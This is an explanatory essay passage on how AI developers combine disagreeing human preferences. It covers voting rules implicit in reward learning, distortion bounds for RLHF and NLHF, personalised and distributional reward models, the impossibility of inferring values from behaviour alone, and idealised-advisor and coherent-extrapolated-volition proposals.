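Annotators may disagree even if the company draws a flawless random sample from its target population and every annotator understands the question in the same way, answers sincerely, and would give the same answer next week. A company that trains one model for everybody then has to combine their answers somehow.

### Majorities and averages

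Suppose a patient asks a model about a serious diagnosis, and the model can give a blunt answer (A) or a tactful one (B). Of the people asked to rate these answers, 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% can't bear bluntness and value A at 0 and B at 1.

If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, while the average value of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. B is much better on average because the people who prefer A value B almost as much.

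The votes don't show how strongly anyone feels. If the 60% who prefer A had valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, they would have voted the same way, but A would have had the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.46. So the 60% vote share is an unbiased estimate of the share of people who prefer A, but no calculation can turn it into an unbiased estimate of the difference in average value.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover even the order of the average values from such comparisons, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who choose with some randomness.

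Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less often, and some students never find out how they could afford college. A more representative sample wouldn't help if most users really do have high incomes.

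The average isn't always the better target, though, because it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this could be quite dangerous.

### Which answers get compared

When a vague answer (C) is added, the 60% rank A first, then B, then C, and the 40% rank B first, then C, then A. Each cell in the table gives the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

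| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If the company compares only A and B, A wins. If it compares all three pairs equally often and adds up the win rates, B wins, although nobody's preferences have changed and C is nobody's favourite.

Ranking options by their summed or average win rates is known as the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward learning ranks answers in this way when it pools people with different preferences and the reward model doesn't know who made each choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate that it predicts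 for each answer y equals the actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(y)-r(z)))}$$

The right-hand side increases with the score r(y), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. The formula has only one score for each answer, and no set of three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table.

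The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists. Halpern and colleagues state a more general version in which some answers can appear more often than others. The reward model then ranks answers by how often they beat a random answer from the developer's pool. If A and B are equally common in the pool, A scores highest when C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B scores highest when C makes up more.

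This matters because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the pool contains three versions of A, three of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between versions of the same answer. A ranks first, but adding one more paraphrase of C puts B ahead. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that even an exact copy of an existing answer can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

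Real reward models don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because a single network has to score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a simplified setting, such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The Borda count is therefore best seen as an idealised description of what reward learning does.

Many developers also replace several annotators' choices with a single majority label before training, which looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the result changes and A comes first.

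It isn't obvious which rule is better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts it as a failure that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here. But 40% rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The Borda count also rewards lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, the sums would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

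### How much average value can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a training method can do if the goal is the highest average value. They define its distortion as the worst case of

$$\frac{\text{best average value that any model could achieve}}{\text{average value that the trained model achieves}}$$

In the first example, a model that gives answer A has a ratio of 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57.

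In the model, people give each answer a value between 0 and 1, but when choosing between two answers they don't always pick the one they value more. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with an answer's score equal to its value times β, which measures how reliably choices follow values. When β is about 4.6, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

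This randomness is useful because people choose less consistently when they care less. With a β of 4.6, the 60% who slightly prefer A choose it only 61% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. A gets about 37% of the votes, so B, the better answer, wins. A would get a majority only if β were above about 16.

But even this information isn't always enough. Suppose that 19% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With the same β, the votes split almost exactly evenly, although A's average value is 0.19 and B's is about 0.08. If we swap the labels A and B, the votes still split evenly but B is now more than twice as valuable. Nobody could tell the two populations apart from one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind, with many possible answers, to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

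$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that does at least as well as any other mixture in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. In the example with three answers, it would always give A if people always chose the answer they ranked higher.

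RLHF has a worse guarantee, and the table shows that how much worse depends on whether the developer limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The table covers the case where the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently.

| | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.34 when β is 4.6 | 2.34 when β is 4.6 |
| NLHF | 2.34 when β is 4.6 | 2.34 when β is 4.6 |
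| RLHF | More than 2.34 and at most about 5.5 when β is 4.6 | Can grow exponentially with β |

When β is large, the best possible guarantee on distortion grows like β/2. Without a limit on change, RLHF's distortion grows at least like β and at most like β²/4.

The exponential result comes from a population in which a large majority loves one answer, mildly likes a second and sees no value in a third, which a tiny minority loves. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular answer, so the scores of the other two mainly reflect how often they beat it. Because of the minority, the third answer beats it slightly more often than the second does, and so scores higher than the second. If the starting model almost never writes the popular answer, the limit on how far training can change the model keeps that answer rare. That leaves the other two, and RLHF trains the model to give the third, which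 only the tiny minority likes.

Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer's choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. They are concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by popular vote, because it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

These are worst cases, so they show what a method can't guarantee but don't measure how well it usually does. The exponential result also requires a large mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They consider 2.34 quite a reasonable guarantee. All of their bounds take average value as the goal, whereas a company that wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to regret choosing A over B in the first example.

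### Deciding what to estimate

Liu and colleagues see the central statistical challenge as deciding what to estimate, before fitting a richer model. The possible targets they list are an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate. The values in the first example show how much this decision matters.

| Target | Best answer |
|---|---|
| What most people prefer | A, by 60 to 40 |
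| Average value | B, by 0.94 to 0.6 |
| Value to the larger group | A, by 1.0 to 0.9 |
| Value to whichever group does worse (one kind of robust target) | B, by 0.9 to 0 |
| Value to each user | A for the 60% and B for the 40% |

After choosing a target, the developer has to check whether it can be estimated from the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per annotator, a developer can't tell whether people are all indifferent or are evenly divided and feel strongly. A developer who wants to avoid serving any group poorly needs to know which is true. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is.

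*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how asking annotators the same question more than once can distinguish lasting disagreement from random choice. Suppose the votes split 50–50. If people are permanently divided, two different annotators will disagree half the time, but no annotator will disagree with their own earlier answer. If everyone is choosing at random, both rates will be 50%. The gap between the two rates therefore measures lasting disagreement. A developer might personalise the model if people are permanently divided, but there would be nothing to personalise if they are choosing at random. The paper tests this only on simulated data.

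### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), an early method, made the choice of annotators explicit. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate any online comment for toxicity. The user then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, with equal numbers of White, Hispanic, Asian American and Black jurors. The system draws many such juries from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

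Eighteen moderators of online communities used Gordon and colleagues' system to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. These differences changed the system's verdict on 14% of comments. Gordon and colleagues say that dataset builders often aim for impartiality, but that a classifier has to represent some people's views more than others' on contested questions such as what counts as harassment.

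Choosing a jury is much like weighting a sample by population, except that the weights are visible and easy to change after data collection. But the jurors' ratings are predictions, which differed from the annotators' actual ratings by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The method also lets whoever runs the system choose the jury. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a successor in which the jurors are personalised reward models and a later stage filters them democratically.

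### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can also represent disagreement by predicting a range of possible scores for each answer, with a probability for each score, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose this method and tested it on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. When it was trained on both, this fell to 53%, which suggests that something missing from the text was affecting people's choices.

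Using the spread can also make a model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to harmless prompts was slightly lower, at 66.2% against 68.2%. But judging an answer by its lowest plausible score is itself a choice of target, because the people or standards most opposed to the answer then determine its score.

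The predicted distributions can also be wrong, because the method treats the values of the two answers as independent, as if one random person had rated A and another had rated B. With the true values from the first example, it would predict that A wins 48% of the time, when A actually wins 60%, so it would fit the votes better with the wrong distributions. Collecting several ratings of the same answer is one way to check the predictions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares its predictions with repeated human ratings and finds that annotators often fall into clusters or opposing camps, which a single bell curve would miss.

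### A model for each user

In the first example, giving each person their favourite answer achieves an average value of 1.0, which no single answer can match. Personalised reward models are designed to do this by learning what each user likes. They usually represent each user's preferences as a different mixture of a few shared components.

It is still hard to say how well this works. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer met a particular user's requirements and the other was written to ignore them. The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash. But the models didn't see the user's profile in the main tests, so this score mostly shows how well a model can do with only a general sense of what makes a good answer. Human raters also found the answers that met the requirements somewhat more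 helpful in general, so the models may have chosen them partly for that reason. The better personalisation methods reached about 67% in two of the three subject areas, compared with 58% to 61% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, but another did no better than guessing. The dataset has only one question per user, which is very little for a method meant to learn about individuals.

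Groups are a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF so that its guarantee holds for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. Someone has to list the groups beforehand, and small groups need more data. The distortion for a group can approach 1 if all its members have the same favourite answer, but a group whose members disagree gets only the general guarantee.

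Personalisation also has drawbacks that a user's own ratings may not reflect. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that it will narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs.

### Comparing one person's values with another's

Any target that adds or averages people's values assumes that those values are on the same scale. In the first example, suppose the 60% feel everything about diagnoses ten times as strongly as the 40% do, so that they value A at 10 and B at 9. They would still make the same choices, but the average would now be 6 for A and 5.8 for B, so A would become the better answer.

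Economists sometimes defend adding up utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that each person's choices between gambles, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles when every individual is. Society must then maximise the sum of individual utilities. But a person's choices between gambles stay the same if we multiply all of their utilities by ten, so the choices alone can't show which numbers to add.

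Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. deal with this by assuming that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. Under the second assumption, consistent choices are a sign of strong feeling, so an annotator who answers carelessly looks like someone who hardly cares, and counts for less. Some of the models that Liu et al. survey give each annotator a separate β, but if people's values differ too, we can infer only β multiplied by the difference in value from their choices. An annotator with strong feelings and a low β would make the same choices as one with weak feelings and a high β.

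Jury learning has a similar problem, because averaging the jurors' ratings assumes that one juror's "very toxic" is as bad as another's. Counting votes avoids comparing strengths of feeling, but only by giving a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. A personalised model can avoid the comparison only when an answer affects no one but the person who asked for it. For example, a user may like the blunt email a model drafts to his manager, but the email also affects the manager.

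## Would a complete record of human behaviour reveal what people value?

Suppose a company has a record of everything people have ever done, including every purchase, vote and conversation, and can predict what each person would do in any other situation. Nobody is missing from the data, so there is no selection bias, and nobody had to answer an annotator's artificial questions. If any data could be unbiased about human values before someone chose a target, these surely would be.

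Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal is given as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the behaviour to the reward function. This would be fairly easy if people always did what best served their own goals, but they forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, so someone may miss a deadline without wanting to.

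Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her skills, habits and biases. Her behaviour, or policy, is the result of applying one to the other:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

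An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. It is a bit like trying to find two numbers when you know only that they multiply to 12. They could be 3 and 4, 1 and 12, or −3 and −4.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function is compatible with a complete record of human behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

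### A smoker who says she wants to quit

Dana accepts a cigarette whenever someone offers her one, but says she wants to quit whenever someone asks her about smoking. The table gives four explanations of her behaviour. In all four, refusing a cigarette and saying that she doesn't want to quit each have a reward of zero.

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for saying she wants to quit | What the planner does |
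|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | +1 | Picks the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | Picks the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes and says she wants to quit, whatever the rewards |
| Addicted | −1 | +1 | Picks the action with the higher reward, but always accepts a cigarette |

All four explanations predict exactly what Dana does. On the rational explanation, she enjoys smoking and the approval she gets for saying she wants to quit. The addicted explanation is probably closest to what most people would say about her. An AI system designed to help Dana would buy her cigarettes if it assumed the rational explanation and help her quit if it assumed the addicted one. On the indifferent explanation, nothing it did would matter to her.

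The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations can be constructed in the same way for any behaviour. Let R<sub>π</sub> be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. Given R<sub>π</sub>, a planner that always picks the highest reward will reproduce the person's behaviour. A planner that always picks the lowest reward will do the same given −R<sub>π</sub>. More observations won't rule these explanations out. If Dana enrols in a course for people who want to stop smoking, we can keep the rational explanation by adding a reward of 1 for enrolling.

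So the same complete record supports estimates of +1, 0 and −1 for the value Dana places on smoking. If the true value is −1, a system that assumes she is rational will be wrong by 2 points, and more data can't correct the error because the record is already complete.

A simulation in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, shows what can depend on this. A system recommends videos to users who have five preferences, such as liking a certain genre, and five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that a user watches a video to the end is

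$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ<sub>R</sub> measures how far the video is from her preferences and Δ<sub>p</sub> how far it is from her irrationalities. The formula treats the two in the same way. If we swapped the labels, calling the weakness for cliffhangers a preference and the taste in genres an irrationality, every viewing record would be exactly as probable as before.

But the labels matter to the user, because Gorman and Armstrong assume that she benefits only when a video matches her preferences. When a system with complete information about its users chose the videos they were most likely to finish, they finished 77% of them. Their average score was −2.4, worse than the 0 they would have scored by doing something else. When a system chose the videos closest to their preferences, users finished only 46%, but their average score was about +3.

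### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might hope to find Dana's values the same way, since it seems contrived to suppose that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is a planner and a reward that together produce it. With one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", the program that prints this pair can print the behaviour. Another short instruction turns the behaviour into the indifferent explanation ("do this whatever the reward"), and others turn it into the rational and anti-rational ones. The shortest programs for these three explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the program for the simplest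 one.

The explanation that Dana is addicted needs an exception for cigarettes. A realistic account of a person would need a huge number of such exceptions, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what people want from such errors has to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the true explanation is probably far from the simplest, so a preference for simplicity would count against the true explanation.

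This last step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, and their arguments for it are informal. Perhaps some short theory of human error is waiting to be found. But another of their results would survive that discovery. Given any planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

This takes only a few extra symbols, so an explanation in which Dana hates everything she seems to love is about as simple as the one it reverses. Choosing the simpler explanation is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite.

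The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true account of human values was a single character long, but only if they already knew that account. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, would fail because the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward and the rational one has a very simple planner.

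They argue that an observer needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply it. One example is "Dana's choices are unreliable when there is a cigarette in front of her". Gorman and Armstrong give others: people who are red in the face and shouting insults are probably angry, and this is not a good thing; moral values matter more than matters of taste; and a person's unconscious prejudices shouldn't count among her values. They think writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

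### Reading each other

The obvious reply is that people understand each other all the time, and nobody who knew Dana would seriously consider the anti-rational explanation. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely. We can also infer values that someone has never shown in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he presumably cares about.

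Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A computer could use the same assumptions. They would rule out most of the absurd explanations, and are probably all we need for scorpions.

But using the shared assumptions is still a choice, and it gives a definite answer only where people share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which of two gambling strategies was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People also disagree about addiction. Some would say that Dana's cravings interfere with what she wants, and others that people who keep smoking after they know the risks have shown what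 they want. A developer who programs a system to interpret people "as people do" chooses one of these views by default, perhaps without noticing.

### What people say, and what else they do

Dana's saying that she wants to quit doesn't prove that she values quitting. A complete record already includes everything she has said, and under the rational explanation, her words are one more thing she does for a reward. To treat them as a report of her values, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That is often reasonable, but not always, since some people answer without having an opinion. Gorman and Armstrong think that neither statements nor choices are enough, because people often don't say what they really want and often don't choose it either.

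More context helps in a similar way. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can fold and let him win, or call and have them compare cards. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is stronger. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

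We could probably find out which was true by watching Alice play when she knew what cards Bob had. If she called only when her hand was better, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But that conclusion assumes that she plays sensibly when she knows the cards. An Alice who wanted Bob to win but always did the opposite of what she intended would play in exactly the same way.

Looking inside Alice's head would provide evidence that no record of behaviour contains. If she were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether it estimated the strength of Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could work, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. If values are facts about people's minds, they might still exist in the brain even though behaviour doesn't determine them. Finding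 them there would require a way to tell which brain activity represents a want and which represents a craving that the person would rather not have, which is the question Dana's case originally raised.

### Ambiguity that makes no difference

Some of the ambiguity about a person's rewards is harmless, such as the scale we measure them on. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave and when it matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the decision that somebody wants to base on it. The ambiguity does no harm if, for the true reward function R and any other reward function R′,

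$$f(R') = f(R) \ \text{ implies } \ g(R') = g(R)$$

Every reward function that fits the data has to lead to the same decision. For example, suppose an alternative reward function gives Dana a bonus for entering a shop and takes it away when she leaves, adjusted for the delay. The two cancel out, so a system acting on this reward function would still choose the same actions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for several standard models of how people choose, the remaining ambiguity isn't a problem as long as the system works in the environment where it learned. There is no such guarantee in a new environment. Suppose half the people who take Dana's course quit smoking and half don't. Dana values quitting at 1 and continuing to smoke at 0, so the course is worth 0.5 to her. Staying at home is worth 0.2, so she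 goes. But she would also go if she valued quitting at 0 and continuing to smoke at 1, because the course would still be worth 0.5.

Now a better course opens, and 90% of the people who take it quit. The course is worth 0.9 to Dana under her true values but only 0.1 under the other values, which is less than staying at home. A system that had learned the wrong values would have predicted everything she did before, but it would now advise her against the course. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the learned reward almost completely unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences from before. That will often be the case when people use an AI system for new purposes.

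These results also assume that we already know the person's planner. They don't apply to a choice between R and −R with opposite planners, where the ambiguity matters a great deal. Skalse and Abate find that even a small mistake about the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One of their examples is the discount factor, which represents how much less a person cares about a reward the later it comes. If Dana smokes, she may care very little about illness in thirty years, or she may care a lot and fail to act on it. So this reply shows that much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless once someone has chosen the right normative assumption, at least until circumstances change, but someone still has to make that choice.

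### Learning the planner

If we knew what someone wanted in one task, we could identify their mistakes and correct for them in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated decision-makers who moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small reward on the way to a large one. Half of them also chose with some randomness.

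Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, so that it could learn how a decision-maker planned. The network then inferred the unknown rewards in 1,000 other tasks. They compared this method with four others, scoring each by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

| How the system treated the planner | Average score |
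|---|---|
| Assumed that it was perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed that it was rational with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it without known rewards, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. With no assumption about how good the decision-maker was, the system learned almost nothing useful about what the decision-maker wanted. It did well with either assumption, though using a network to model planning lowered the score. When the decision-maker was perfect, an exact model of its planning scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned models.

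This method still makes normative assumptions, but one of them is easy to see because somebody has to write down the rewards in the known tasks, which is simple for a chess game. The method also assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks, and Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. We may therefore learn very little from Dana's mistakes at chess about whether smoking is a mistake. To learn about that, we would need tasks in which we already knew what she wanted when she was craving a cigarette.

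*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more general assumption, called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, so many apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts. Lighting a cigarette out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of thinking about it each time. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people made after long deliberation, and so perhaps more to Dana's enrolment in the course than to any single cigarette. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that simplicity couldn't solve.

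Assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make sensible use of limited brainpower, might help because it would rule out an anti-rational planner. But resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it partly on normative grounds, because it lets us understand people as rational while forgiving their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt a related idea, that biases can be treated as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice and would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, which they certainly don't.

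### Learning from text

Language models may already have the assumptions that an observer needs. They learn from text in which people describe, excuse and criticise each other's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this has taught them roughly what many evaluative words mean, such as "helpful" and "honest". If we described Dana to a language model and asked what she wanted, it would probably answer that she was struggling with an addiction, and would be very unlikely to give the answer that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

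In practice, this may be the best reply to the theorem. The developer doesn't have to list thousands of assumptions, because the model picks them up from the way people write. This reply doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who never denied that a system could adopt human assumptions if it had access to them. The sentences people write are also behaviour, so the anti-rational explanation fits them too. The model avoids that explanation because its developers trained it to continue text as people would, and then used it as if what people write about each other were mostly true.

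It also makes the choice by default more clearly than the other replies do. The model's view of addiction depends on who wrote the text, what the developers left out and how they trained the model afterwards. A model that had read mostly medical journals might describe Dana differently from one that had read mostly tobacco advertisements. Both would have learned accurately from their data, so we would need a view about which of them was right about Dana to call either one biased.

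### What a better-informed person would want

Perhaps we should ask what Dana would want if she weren't making mistakes, instead of looking for her values in her actual behaviour. Philosophers have developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person. In the 1980s Peter Railton proposed that someone's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of his situation and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

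The informed Lonnie is an advisor. The question is what he would want the thirsty Lonnie to drink, not what he would like to drink himself, since he may not be thirsty. This gives developers the kind of definite target they need. Actual choices would be biased evidence about a person's good whenever they differed systematically from the advisor's recommendations.

The theory works best when someone is mistaken about an ordinary fact. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who smokes only because he falsely believes it has a negligible effect on his health. An advisor who knew the facts would want him to stop. Dana's case is harder because she already knows the facts. Her advisor could be Dana without the craving, who would easily recommend quitting, or a Dana who vividly imagines both lung disease and months of withdrawal, who might be less sure. Railton's standard of vivid knowledge seems to fit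 the second better, but one could object that the advisor shouldn't have cravings, because they distort judgement.

In 1994 David Sobel raised a more basic doubt about whether there is a single fully informed self. To compare two lives, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside. But the experience of some lives depends on not knowing about the others. Life in a closed religious community, for example, is different for somebody who remembers living in New York. Sobel considered letting the advisor live each life without remembering the others and then recover all the memories at the end, but he doubted that this would produce one trustworthy verdict. He also thought the advisor might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

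Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the advisor may lack authority. Someone who could fully appreciate every possible life would need abilities and a personality very different from Dana's, so Dana could reasonably ask why she should care what this person wants for her. If we keep the advisor similar enough to Dana for the advice to feel like her own, the advisor can't take in all the information.

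A defender could answer both objections by saying that the advisor needs only the facts that bear on a particular choice, such as whether to drink milk. This seems right for Lonnie, and it explains why correcting factual mistakes is usually uncontroversial. But somebody then has to decide which facts bear on the choice and how far to change the person, and those decisions are normative assumptions.

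### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extends a similar idea from one person to everybody. He proposes that a very powerful AI should at first act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be and had grown up further together.

In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky then considers a Fred who has decided to murder Steve. This Fred says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. He would be horrified at the plan if he became more like the person he hopes to be, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The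 same reasoning would count in favour of Dana quitting if she wishes she didn't want to smoke.

Yudkowsky anticipated several of the difficulties with idealised selves. He writes that different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs, and asks whether the present Fred would even recognise them. He calls unpredictability in the extrapolation "spread", contradictions among a person's wishes "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining the result to the present person "distance". In his view, the AI should be much slower to act on a distant wish than to heed a distant warning. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem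 alone, ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

These precautions limit the damage from a bad extrapolation and are a sensible response to Sobel's worry that there may be no unique answer, but they don't determine which extrapolation procedure to use. Yudkowsky jokes that the name could apply to a process that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. His solution is to extrapolate people as they would wish, so that Fred's own volition determines which of his desires should count. But the AI needs an initial procedure to work out what Fred would wish, and a different one might give a different result. To predict that Fred would be horrified, the AI must also distinguish convictions from rationalisations among his present thoughts, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it can't do this from his behaviour alone.

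The proposal also includes a rule for combining people's wishes, under which strong, clear wishes from 10% of humanity might outweigh weak, muddled ones from 60%. Applying this rule requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which their choices alone don't reveal either. So coherent extrapolated volition specifies a population and outlines a construct and a combining rule, but all three depend on choices Yudkowsky made when he wrote the proposal.

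### Should preferences be the target?

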